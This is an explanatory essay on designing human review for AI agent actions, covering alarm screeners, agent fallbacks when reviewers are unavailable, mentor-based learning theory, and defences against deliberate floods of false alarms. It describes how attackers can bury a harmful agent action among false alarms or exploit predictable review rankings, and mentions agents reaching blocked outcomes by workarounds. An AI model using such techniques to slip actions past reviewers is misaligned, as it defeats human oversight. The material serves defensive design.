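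The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, and radiologists used AI for 260,739 of them, according to *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that they also called back slightly fewer women for further tests with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, and that the share of those women who had cancer rose from 14.9% to 17.9%. The higher detection seen in MASAI therefore also occurred outside its Swedish programme. Without counts of interval cancers, though, we can't tell how many cancers the readers missed.

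Mammography also offers direct evidence of misses shared by AI and radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied AI to old mammograms whose outcomes were known. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. The older version's figures were 87.1% and 45.0%, so the update improved detection of the cancers radiologists were already finding but not of the ones they had missed.

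Part of that gap is unavoidable. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists found no abnormality in 69% of cases. Only the other 31% may have been mistakes a better reader would have avoided.

At these rates, a screener could perform worse than expected in the running example. Suppose it passes 93.5% of the 7 harmful cases that the strict threshold would flag, but only 44.5% of the 2 subtler ones. It then passes 7.4 of the 9, or 83%, and reviewers catch 6.7 a day instead of 7.7, barely more than the 6.3 they catch with the strict threshold. A team that tested the screener only on harmful cases its reviewers had already caught would believe it was passing nearly 94%.

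### Deciding what a screener may clear

When a screener clears an alarm, the chance that the case is harmful falls but doesn't reach zero. Case A is 2% likely to be harmful, with a loss of 1,000. A harmful case has a 5% chance of being cleared and a harmless one a 90% chance, so after clearance the chance of harm is

0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.9) = 0.11%.

A review that catches 90% of harmful cases would then save about 1 on average, which is below a cutoff of 5, so the system can accept the clearance. If the screener flags only 70% of harmful cases like A, the chance of harm after clearance is 0.68% and a review saves about 6, so a person should still see the case. If the loss were 10,000, a review would save about 10 even with the better screener.

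The team therefore needs a pass rate for each type of severe action, so people have to review some of the alarms that the screener cleared. If the team has no reliable estimate for a type of action, it can send those actions directly to a person. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, set up auto mode so that it can't approve messages to other people. Claude Code also has a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier must never approve. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

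Alarms that go straight to a person use up the reviewers' spare capacity. In the running example, the screener leaves room for about 40 such alarms a day before the total exceeds 100. Simple rules can save some of that room. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it, and having every layer expose the evidence the next one needs. For example, a fixed rule can detect whether a command touches the production database, while a model may be needed to judge whether the user asked for it. If the screener then passes the alarm on, the reviewer should see the exact command, what it would affect and the user's request, because with only a risk score the reviewer would have to start the investigation again.

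## Deciding what the agent does when no reviewer is free

Even after good screening, an alarm can go off when every reviewer is busy or asleep. Queue-aware rules keep some cases out of a long queue, but the agent still has to handle those cases. It can wait, take a safer step, refuse, or proceed and leave a record.

### The four fallback actions

If the agent waits, the decision stays with a person. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a software layer that checks an agent's actions before they run. The layer suspends a deferred action until a person approves or rejects it, a time limit expires, or new information arrives. If a person approves the action, the system checks it again under current conditions before releasing it. This second check makes sense after a long wait, since a database table that was unused at 9:00 may be in use by evening.

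The agent can take a safer step that does part of the job, such as moving files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. Such steps are often available, as Trębacz and colleagues found with Codex. But an agent trying to finish a task may reach the same harmful result by another route, so OpenAI instructs Codex not to pursue a blocked outcome through a workaround.

Systems usually block an action when the request for approval times out. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists the options as a second reviewer, a manager or a safe fallback, which typically blocks the action. OpenAI advises developers who build their own checks to "fail closed", blocking the action if review times out or becomes unavailable. OpenAI also tells the Codex agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe, so the agent can reasonably ask again later, though it shouldn't after a denial.

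The agent can proceed and record what it did when someone can undo the action. If the action is irreversible, telling a person afterwards is "notification rather than control" (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026).

### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of acting

Suppose an agent wants to delete an old database table to free up space. There is a 0.5% chance that something still needs the table, in which case the loss would be 10,000. The expected loss from acting alone is therefore 0.005 × 10,000 = 50. Each hour of waiting adds a loss of 5, so it is worth waiting four hours for a reviewer, for a loss of 20, but not twelve hours, for a loss of 60.

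The agent should then look for an option that costs less than 50. Suppose a backup costs 25 and reduces the possible loss to 1,000, the cost of an outage while someone restores the table. Backing up and deleting then costs 25 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 30. Refusing costs 40 because the task stays undone.

| Fallback action | Four-hour queue | Twelve-hour queue | Twelve-hour queue, 2.75% chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
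| Wait | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Back up, then delete | 30 | 30 | 52.5 |
| Refuse | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Delete without review | 50 | 50 | 275 |

If a backup already exists, the loss from deleting the table is only 5, the same as from waiting an hour. The agent should then delete the table and record the deletion, unless a reviewer will be free within the hour.

The table assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they catch 90% of harmful cases, a tenth of the risk remains after review. This adds 5 to the cost of waiting and reduces the longest wait that is still better than acting alone from ten hours to nine.

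The last column shows the effect of uncertainty about the probability. If the 0.5% comes from one harmful deletion among 200 similar ones, its 95% interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.75%. At the upper end, deleting without review has an expected loss of 275, and refusing becomes the option with the lowest expected loss for a twelve-hour queue.

Whether to use the upper end of the probability range is debatable. If 10,000 covers the whole loss, only the average probability matters, and the upper end exaggerates the danger. But a system that applies the same wrong estimate to thousands of actions repeats the error each time. An agent that refuses today can also still delete the table tomorrow, but it can't undo an irreversible deletion. A reasonable approach is to use the average for reversible actions and something closer to the upper end for irreversible ones.

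### When the agent doesn't know how long it will wait

So far the agent has known the length of the queue. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants in an office that often could not tell when, or whether, a person would answer. They rescheduled meetings and volunteered people for presentations, and they sent questions to people's workstations, handheld computers and phones. In early tests, an assistant that had handed a decision to a person waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room expecting someone who might not come.

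The researchers then had the assistants wait at most five minutes before acting alone. When one wait timed out, an assistant mistakenly canceled the group's weekly research meeting. Another assistant postponed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times because it didn't account for the combined nuisance of the delays.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a planned sequence, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting, asking again and only then deciding. For a plan that asks a person and acts alone at time *T*, the expected value is

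the sum, over each possible answer time *t* before *T*, of P(answer at *t*) × (value of the person's decision − cost of waiting until *t*), plus P(no answer by *T*) × (value of the agent's decision − cost of waiting until *T*).

The agent picks the sequence and times with the highest expected value. Postponing a meeting does some harm, but it reduces the harm of waiting longer. Scerri and colleagues used the resulting system for over six months, during which it made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control.

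In the database example, the agent's best option without an answer is to make the backup, which costs 30. Waiting another hour costs 5, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an answer within that hour is above one in six (5 ÷ 30). If the last reviewer goes home at 18:00, the agent should make the backup then instead of waiting overnight.

### What the theory of asking a mentor guarantees

An agent that uses the upper end of an interval would refuse everything new, because it can't rule out even a very high chance of harm from an action it has never experienced. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) solves this problem by giving a pessimistic agent a mentor, a person or known-safe program that can choose an action for it.

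The idealised agent holds many models of the world, each weighted by its probability given the evidence. It adds models in order of probability until their combined weight exceeds, say, 95% of the total, and values each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and estimates how well the mentor would do. The mentor takes over if this estimate beats the agent's best worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

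Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent asks its mentor for help eventually falls to zero, while its performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, which can include disasters that the designers didn't know how to describe. However, the proofs assume that one of the agent's models is the true one. The result about asking also gives no time limit, so a designer can't tell whether the agent will need a thousand questions or a billion. Computing the agent's decisions is infeasible unless its set of models is very simple.

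*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives bounds for finite periods. It first proves that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The proof divides situations into many small sections, where an answer about one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section it never asked about. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, and over enough steps these risks add up to near certainty.

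The positive result requires that the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn, and that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. The agent mostly follows what it has learned, but asks when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the same action. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning. As the time period grows, the rate of asking and the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor both go to zero.

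The rate of asking can fall very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions in *T* steps grows as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps, that is 100,000 questions when *n* is 1 and about 720,000 when *n* is 10. When *n* is 10, the bound on the rate halves only after about four trillion times as many steps. These are upper limits, and an agent may need far fewer questions in practice, but they don't guarantee that a complex agent will soon fit within a small attention budget.

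*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the two figures to about 32,000 and 530,000. It also extends the result to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. Without help, this is impossible, because an untried action might lead to permanently high or permanently low rewards, and the agent can find out which only by trying it.

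All these guarantees assume that the mentor answers every question before the agent acts. Suppose 100 questions go unanswered, the agent acts anyway, and each action has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Refusing to act avoids this risk only if refusing is itself safe, and these theories don't assume that the agent has a safe way to refuse.

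*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers part of this gap by modelling a supervisor who can leave. When the supervisor leaves, the agent stops seeing rewards, but the task and the rewards the supervisor would have given stay the same, so silence means neither approval nor disapproval. But the model concerns missing feedback about actions the agent takes, so it doesn't cover what the agent should do while it lacks permission to act.

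### Spending the budget before the agent has learned much

Agents that learn from a mentor request help most often at the start, when almost everything is unfamiliar. In the running example, a new agent might flag half of its 10,000 daily cases for review, but reviewers can judge only 100. The agent would then take the fallback action in 98% of the flagged cases, at the stage when it has learned the least.

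Giving the new agent fewer cases avoids this. If it has to ask a reviewer about half of them, it can handle 200 a day within the budget, and the team can add more as it asks less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends relaxing approval requirements only as agents demonstrate reliability.

*Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) examines when it hurts an agent to use its limited feedback requests early. The agent requests feedback on actions it has already taken, not permission to act. If it faces the same choice in every round, asking as early as possible loses nothing, because an answer is equally informative whenever it comes.

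This fails when an adversary controls which cases arrive. In the researchers' example, there are two kinds of case, and a question is available in about half of all rounds. The adversary presents the first kind whenever a question is available and the second kind whenever none is. So an agent that asks at every opportunity learns nothing about the second kind, and its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

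Efroni and colleagues propose that the agent ask only when its uncertainty about an action's reward is greater than about 1/√*B*, where *B* is the number of questions allowed so far. With 100 questions allowed and rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent asks when its uncertainty is above 0.1. It therefore asks less about familiar cases and has questions left for unfamiliar ones that arrive later. The rule doesn't account for how much damage a mistake would do, so a deference trigger would still need to reserve some questions for actions that could do severe damage.

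### Acting or stopping by default

The default matters most when alarms far exceed the budget. Suppose the running example uses the loose threshold, and reviewers judge the first 100 of the day's 509 alarms. If alarms arrive evenly over eight hours, the budget runs out after about 94 minutes. About 7.2 of the remaining 409 alarms are true.

| Default for unanswered alarms | Harmful cases stopped | Harmless cases blocked without review |
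|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.6 | 0 |
| Stop | 8.8 | 402 |

Stopping prevents more harm than even the screener did, but it blocks about 56 harmless actions for every harmful one. If each wrongly blocked action causes a loss of 3, stopping is worthwhile only when a harmful action would cause a loss above about 167. A designer could therefore have the agent record and proceed with actions whose possible loss is 10, and stop those whose possible loss is 1,000.

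Stopping can also be dangerous. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and delayed answers added to the congestion.

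According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, over 1,500 of the cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that caused the outage. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and ask for remote help when unsure. He called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

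Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that one stopped car usually does little harm, but 1,500 can block streets and one another. The harm from waiting therefore depends on how many agents are waiting. A designer who rates it at 5 an hour for a single agent should rate it higher when a common cause could stop hundreds at once.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". The cars should then send remote staff fewer questions during events like the one that caused the backlog. This is a good trade only if remote staff rarely changed what a car was going to do in a way that prevented a mistake. The company declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge its staff could handle.

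Waymo's backlog was unintentional, but if an agent stops by default, anyone who can raise alarms can stop it deliberately. In the running example, someone who triggers 100 false alarms at the start of the day can use up the attention budget and block every later action that needs approval, without deceiving any reviewer. Acting by default prevents attackers from halting the system this way, but the same 100 alarms would then let later harmful actions through without review.

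## Withstanding a deliberate flood of false alarms

Someone who wants a harmful action to get past review can trigger many false alarms around it, hoping that reviewers miss the real one. This can work even if the detector flags the harmful action. Reviewers may run out of time before they reach the real alarm, or they may reach it and approve the action because they have stopped looking carefully.

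Working faster won't solve this. At the running example's 4.8 minutes per alarm, a flood of 2,000 would take 160 reviewer-hours, twenty times what the team has in a day. True alarms can get lost even when nobody adds false ones on purpose. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, 2017) cites the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, where security software raised alarms that staff missed among the others.

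### Floods of login requests

Attackers already flood employees with login requests. Many companies ask employees to approve each login on their phone after entering a password, so an attacker with a stolen password can send repeated requests by trying to log in again and again. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, explains that people may approve a request by accident, to stop the notifications, or because they assume it is genuine. If a person has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each request, the attacker's chance of getting in rises from 5% with five requests to 63% with 100.

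This happened to an Uber contractor in September 2022. Uber's *Security update* (2022) reports that the approval step kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and gained wider access to internal tools. According to DomainTools, Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found such floods in 14% of social engineering incidents (attacks that work by manipulating people).

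CISA recommends number matching as an interim defence. The login screen shows a number, which the user must type into the phone app to approve the request. A user who isn't at the login screen doesn't know the number, so sending more requests doesn't help the attacker. An attacker can still persuade someone to enter the number, and CISA prefers login methods that resist such deception.

NIST, the US standards agency, has since made a similar step mandatory. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* no longer allows methods where the user only compares two codes and taps "approve". The user has to transfer a code between the login session and the phone. Picking the code from a short list isn't enough, because the user might guess it. The guidelines also recommend limiting how many requests a person can receive after their last successful login.

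Number matching is harder to apply to AI agents. Someone who gets a login request knows whether they have just tried to log in, but a reviewer usually has to investigate before judging an agent's action. Requiring reviewers to type a database's name before approving its deletion would prevent accidental approvals, but a tired reviewer could copy the name without considering whether the deletion makes sense. This requirement also can't help with a true alarm that the reviewer never opens.

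### Playing down some alarms so that reviewers finish others

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2022) models a flood of alarms aimed at the operators of an industrial plant. The attacker mixes real attacks with feints, which are fake attacks that take few resources and are meant only to raise alarms. Each alarm has a label showing which part of the plant it concerns and how critical it seems, but the label only imperfectly distinguishes feints from real attacks.

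The operator inspects one alarm at a time. Recognising a real attack takes 15 or 20 seconds on average, while new alarms arrive every 6 to 15 seconds. A new alarm can draw the operator away before they finish the current inspection. If too many arrive during an inspection, the operator also works more slowly.

The system reduces these interruptions by playing down the next few alarms, for example by muting them or showing them in a pale colour. For an operator who would otherwise switch to every new alarm, the chance of finishing the current one is

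*p* × Σ e^(−*βd*) (*βd*)^*n* / *n*!, summing over *n* from 0 to *m*.

Here *m* is the number of alarms the system plays down, *β* is the rate at which alarms arrive, *d* is how long the inspection takes, and *p* is the chance that the operator can identify the attack given enough time. The sum is the chance that no more than *m* new alarms arrive before the operator finishes.

Suppose an alarm arrives every 10 seconds on average, an inspection takes 20 seconds, and *p* is 1.

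| Alarms played down after each inspection starts | Chance of finishing the inspection | Share of all alarms that the operator finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 41% | 20% |
| 2 | 68% | 23% |
| 3 | 86% | 21% |

Playing down two alarms lets the operator finish the most inspections, although the operator then ignores two of every three alarms. Playing down a third alarm makes each inspection more likely to succeed but leaves too many alarms unopened.

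Huang and Zhu use reinforcement learning to choose how many alarms to play down for each label, because the system doesn't know in advance how the attacker or the operator will behave. In their main simulation, the best policy always played down three alarms, the most the system allowed. They measure risk as a running total of costs, where each unfinished alarm costs $300 and each correct decision earns something back. The policy reduced this risk by 16% for three of the four labels and by 20%, from $1,527 to $1,221, for the fourth. As they raised the cost of an unfinished alarm, the best number to play down fell from three to zero for alarms that seemed less critical.

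The policy helped least in the heaviest floods. When a feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack and feints made up more than 80% of attacks, the policy didn't reduce the risk at all. A flood that adds 2,000 false alarms to the running example's usual 100 is well past that point. The benefit also shrank from about $200 to $50 as the operator became better at coping with interruptions. These results come from simulated operators, so a designer would have to test whether real reviewers finish more work when some alarms are less noticeable.

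### Why attackers can exploit a predictable ranking

If reviewers always take the highest-ranked alarms, an attacker who knows the ranking can choose a harmful action that ranks too low for review. Schlenker and colleagues, who developed their model with US Air Force experts, give the example of a team that inspects alarms only from its most valuable computers. An attacker who learns this can attack the other computers indefinitely.

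Partly random selection removes this certainty. Suppose a system raises 100 alarms a day about deleting databases and 100 about outgoing messages. A harmful deletion causes a loss of 1,000, and a harmful message causes a loss of 500. Reviewers can judge only 100 alarms a day, but they never make mistakes. If they always review the deletions, an attacker sends a harmful message and causes a loss of 500.

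If they instead review each deletion with probability two-thirds and each message with probability one-third, the expected loss is 1,000 × 1/3 = 333 from a harmful deletion and 500 × 2/3 = 333 from a harmful message. Even an attacker who knows these probabilities can't cause an expected loss greater than 333.

Random review saves less than ranked review when harm is accidental. If 1% of the alarms of each kind are harmful and nobody is adapting to the policy, reviewing every deletion saves 1,000 a day, while the random policy saves 833. A designer should therefore use more randomness where somebody has a reason to evade review, and keep the ordinary ranking where most harm comes from mistakes.

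Schlenker and colleagues extend this calculation to many sources, levels of severity and analysts with different skills. Computing the best policy exactly is hard in general because some alarms take longer than others, but easy when each analyst needs the same time for every type of alarm. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) applies the idea to auditing database access and also accounts for people who give up on a violation because they are too likely to be caught.

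In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) tested a random policy against an attacker who knows the policy, every alert so far, and which alerts the defender has inspected. They ran recorded network traffic through Suricata, an intrusion detection program, and scaled up the false alerts to imitate a larger network. This gave about 92,000 false alerts every half hour, of which the defender could inspect around 1,000.

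Following Suricata's built-in priorities worked worst. Two top-priority alert types produced about 48,000 of the false alerts, far more than the defender could inspect. Four of the seven attacks raised only lower-priority alerts, so a defender who followed the priorities would never inspect those alerts. Dividing the inspections evenly among alert types did much better, and the learned random policy did 50% better than that.

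The learned policy can also direct inspections to the alert types where an attack is easiest to find. One of the attacks, a botnet, raised 4 alerts of a top-priority type, among about 44,100 false ones, and 106 alerts of a low-priority type, among about 7,300 false ones. If a defender inspects 100 random alerts of one type, the chance of finding at least one from the attack is about 1% for the top-priority type and 76% for the low-priority type.

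To compute their policy, Tong and colleagues train the best attack they can find against the current mix of defences, then the best defence against the current mix of attacks. They add each to that side's options, work out the best mix for both sides, and repeat until neither can improve. Losses were only about 5% higher when the defender misjudged how many attacks the attacker could carry out. The model assumes that inspecting an attack's alert always stops the attack, so it doesn't account for tired reviewers who miss one. *SAC-AP* (2022) uses the same training procedure with a different learning algorithm.

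### When the attacker can add alarms

In these models, the attacker chooses what to do, but false alarms come from ordinary activity. In a deliberate flood, the attacker creates false alarms too. Suppose an attacker adds 900 false alarms about deletions to the earlier example. Even if reviewers use all 100 places on deletions, random selection gives each one only a 10% chance of review, so a harmful deletion still causes an expected loss of 900.

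In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) examine an attacker who can add alarms. They simulated the alert queue at a US Army Research Lab security centre to test a system for managing the alerts. About 1,919 alerts arrived each hour, and analysts could normally inspect 1,920. Overtime and extra staff gave the defender a reserve of 28,800 more inspections to use over two weeks.

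When the attacker could add no more false alerts than the defender had reserve inspections, the average wait never reached the centre's limit of four hours. With 10% more false alerts, the wait exceeded the limit in 22% of hours. Those added alerts amounted to about 5% of the centre's normal traffic. The centre had almost no spare capacity, so a small increase could use up the reserve.

Shah and colleagues then found that an attacker could also exhaust the reserve by provoking an excessive response. The defender could add inspections only in blocks of 60, so it sometimes added more than the extra alerts required. An attacker who exploited this pushed the wait past four hours in 12% of hours. After the researchers retrained the defender against this attack, it let the queue grow somewhat longer before adding inspections, and the average wait stayed below two hours 95% of the time.

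A reserve helps against a small flood or a faulty tool, but it can't keep up with an attacker who generates alarms automatically. The study also measured only queue length, so it doesn't show whether analysts judged the alerts correctly.

### The running example under one flood

Suppose the cases in the running example come from 20 equally busy sources, such as customer accounts that can start agents. One source then produces an extra 2,000 harmless cases a day, all of which score above the strict threshold. There are now 2,100 alarms a day, of which 7 are true, the same number as before.

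The table shows how many harmful cases reviewers catch with each method. The last column gives the chance that they catch an additional harmful case, which the attacker has hidden in the flood and disguised as one of the false alarms.

| Method | Calculation | Harmful cases caught a day | Chance of catching the hidden case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, reviewers read everything | 7 × 0.2 | 1.4 | 20% |
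| Cap of 100, chosen at random | 7 × 100/2,100 × 0.9 | 0.3 | 4% |
| Loose threshold, screener and cap of 100 | 8.55 × 100/259 × 0.9 | 3.0 | Up to 33% |
| Correct grouping | 7 × 0.9 | 6.3 | Under 0.1% |
| Five places for each source | 19 × 0.35 × 0.9 | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Learned deferral, flood looks minor | 7 × 0.9 | 6.3 | 0% |
| Learned deferral, flood looks as severe as true alarms | 7 × 100/2,100 × 0.9 | 0.3 | 4% |

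A cap of 100 alarms keeps reviewers' workload ordinary, so they can still judge carefully, but on average only one harmful case reaches them every three days. Reading every alarm catches more than four times as many harmful cases, even when the reviewers are exhausted.

Both figures are probably too high. Without the cap, reviewers face 2,100 alarms and have 14 seconds for each, but the 20% catch rate comes from a load of 500. With the cap, only one alarm in 300 is true, so reviewers may stop expecting to find anything and catch fewer than 90% of the true ones.

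The screener works behind the loose threshold, as in the earlier example, so it receives 9 harmful and 2,500 harmless cases. It passes on 95% of the harmful ones, or 8.55, and 10% of the harmless ones, or 250. That makes about 259 alarms for 100 places. If the screener cleared 97% of the harmless cases instead of 90%, it would pass on only about 84 alarms, which would all fit, and reviewers would catch about 7.7 harmful cases. If the attacker found false alarms that always got past the screener, reviewers would catch 0.4 harmful cases.

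Grouping works best when the flood is repetitive. The calculation assumes that all 2,000 false alarms form one group, no other alarm joins it, and the reviewer judges the group from a single member. The reviewer can then give the other 100 alarms normal attention. But grouping has to be nearly complete, because if 5% of the flood stays outside the group, those 100 false alarms share the reviewer's attention with the other 100, and catches fall to about 3.1 under the same cap.

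Reserving places by source works even if nobody recognises the flood. Each source normally raises 5 alarms a day, of which 0.35 are true, and has 5 of the 100 places. The flood can fill only its own source's places, so the other 19 sources are unaffected. The even split among alert types that Tong and colleagues tested works similarly, and it beat the built-in priorities without using any information about severity.

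The figure of 6.0 is based on every source raising exactly 5 alarms a day. If the number varies at random around 5, some sources raise more alarms than they have places for while others leave places empty, and reviewers catch only about 4.9. Lending out the empty places recovers most of this loss, but the flooded source must not be able to take them all. The system can prevent that by taking one alarm from each source in turn until the 100 places are full. Reviewers then catch about 5.7.

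Reserved places also work only if an attacker can't easily create or imitate sources. If the attacker controls 10 of the 20 sources, reviewers catch about half as many harmful cases as when the attacker controls one. If anyone can open a thousand free accounts, reserving a place for each account gives no protection. Reserving places by verified customer or company department is safer than reserving them by account name or by an agent's description of itself.

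The calculation for learned deferral assumes that each of the usual 100 alarms has a higher expected saving than any alarm in the flood. This assumption is realistic if the system judges severity from facts it can check, such as whether a command would touch the production database. If it relies on text that the attacker can write, the false alarms may look as severe as the true ones, and the method does no better than a random cap. If they look even more severe, they fill all 100 review places and reviewers catch nothing.

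Because these methods have different weaknesses, it makes sense to combine them. A designer could reserve review places for each source, group repeated alarms within each source, and rank the rest by expected saving. An attacker who varies the false alarms to defeat grouping, or makes them look severe, could still fill only one source's places.

### Making the flood itself an alarm

None of these methods reliably catches the case that the attacker is trying to hide. The three that work best for the other harmful cases almost never catch it, because they keep it from reviewers along with the rest of the flood. The system should therefore treat the flood itself as an incident, raising one top-priority alarm that doesn't count toward the ordinary cap and pausing the source until someone finds the cause.

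CISA gives similar advice about login requests. The phone request comes only after someone has entered the correct password, so a request the user didn't trigger suggests the password has been stolen. The agency recommends that users report such requests and that security staff investigate the ones users deny. At Uber, investigating the first few requests might have stopped the attacker before the contractor accepted one.

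The designer must decide how many alarms count as a flood. In the running example, each source averages 5 alarms a day. If they arrive independently, a daily limit of 15 per source would produce about one false flood alarm every seven months across the 20 sources. If they arrive in groups of five, it would produce more than one a day. With the same grouping, a limit of 30 would produce about one every twelve weeks. A flood of 2,000 alarms over eight hours would reach 30 in about seven minutes.

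An attacker can stay just below the limit, but a flood of that size does much less damage. Twenty-four extra alarms would bring the total to 124, and reviewers who checked a random 100 of them would still catch about 5.1 harmful cases. If review places were reserved for each source, the extra alarms would affect only one source. Turan's simulation of a flood that tires the reviewer suggests another reason to act early, because the attack succeeds only after enough harmless actions have used up the reviewer's capacity.

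While the source is paused, its harmful actions can't run, whether or not the trigger flagged them. Reviewers still catch about 6.0 harmful cases a day from the other 19 sources. The pause delays about 62 legitimate cases an hour. If each delay causes a loss of 3, an hour's pause causes a loss of about 190. The pause is worthwhile if there is more than a 19% chance that the flood hides an action that would otherwise run in that hour and cause a loss of 1,000. Pausing only irreversible actions causes less loss, but it works only if those actions can be recognised.

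Anyone who can raise alarms can halt an agent that stops by default, and can trigger pauses in the same way, so a pause should cover as little as possible. If a web page with planted instructions is making many customers' agents raise alarms, the system should block the page instead of pausing every customer's agent. A reviewer should also be able to lift a pause quickly once the cause turns out to be a harmless fault.

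After the investigation, the team still has about 2,000 alarms from the paused source. Reading them all would take weeks, and approving them as a group could let through the harmful action hidden among them. It is safer to reject them all, since legitimate tasks can be resubmitted once someone has removed the cause. If the attacker also resubmits the harmful action, it arrives among an ordinary day's alarms, where reviewers have a 90% chance of catching it if the trigger flags it.

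## Checking for true alarms that were lost

Under the strict threshold, reviewers in the running example stop 6.3 of the day's 10 harmful cases. The other 3.7 go through, and the team records them as ordinary actions unless somebody later notices the damage. A team that calculated its detection rate from reviewed cases would get 100% instead of the true 70%, because every harmful case it knows about raised an alarm.

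Researchers call this the selective labels problem. People learn whether a case was harmful only if an earlier decision selected it for a closer look. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017. It also describes a medical counterpart, verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong because only some patients get the definitive follow-up test. Training a better model on the same records doesn't solve the problem. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, the model can only extrapolate to the unlabelled cases, and nobody can measure the model's accuracy, or a person's, on those cases.

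Waiting for complaints is also unreliable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Users under-report many harms, and some don't report content they sought out. Pinterest's estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

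A team therefore has to look deliberately for the true alarms it missed. An audit sample of cases that no human saw measures how often the trigger failed to flag a case that needed review. Seeded tests, which are known cases placed among the real alarms, measure how often reviewers overlook a true alarm.

### Auditing cases that nobody reviewed

The strict threshold leaves 9,900 cases a day unreviewed, 3 of them harmful. An auditor who checks 10 of these cases a day and recognizes every harmful one will find them more or less often depending on how the 10 are chosen.

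| Where the 10 daily checks go | Cases a day | Harmful among them | One harmful case found about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unreviewed cases | 9,900 | 3 | 330 days |
| Between the strict and loose thresholds | 409 | 2 | 20 days |
| Below the loose threshold | 9,491 | 1 | 949 days |

Checking cases between the thresholds finds harmful ones about 16 times as often as checking at random. But if the team checks only those cases, it learns nothing about the 9,491 cases below the loose threshold, where a new kind of harm could grow unnoticed. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious insurance claims can lead a system to learn the wrong patterns. It proposes investigating high-scoring claims most often while giving low-scoring ones a small chance of selection.

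The IRS, the US tax agency, audits some tax returns because they probably understate what is owed. It separately audits about 15,000 a year, chosen at random within groups, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used data from the random audits to test whether one programme could do both jobs. Choosing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered a lot of money but gave a badly biased estimate of total unpaid tax. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias.

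If some cases are more likely to be checked than others, the team has to weight what it finds. Each harmful case found counts as 1/*p* cases, where *p* was its chance of being checked. Suppose 8 of the 10 daily checks go to the day's 409 cases between the thresholds, and 2 go to cases below the loose one. A harmful case found between the thresholds then counts as 409 ÷ 8, or about 51 cases. If the auditor finds 4 there in 100 days, the estimate is 4 × 51 ÷ 100, or about 2 a day, which matches the true rate.

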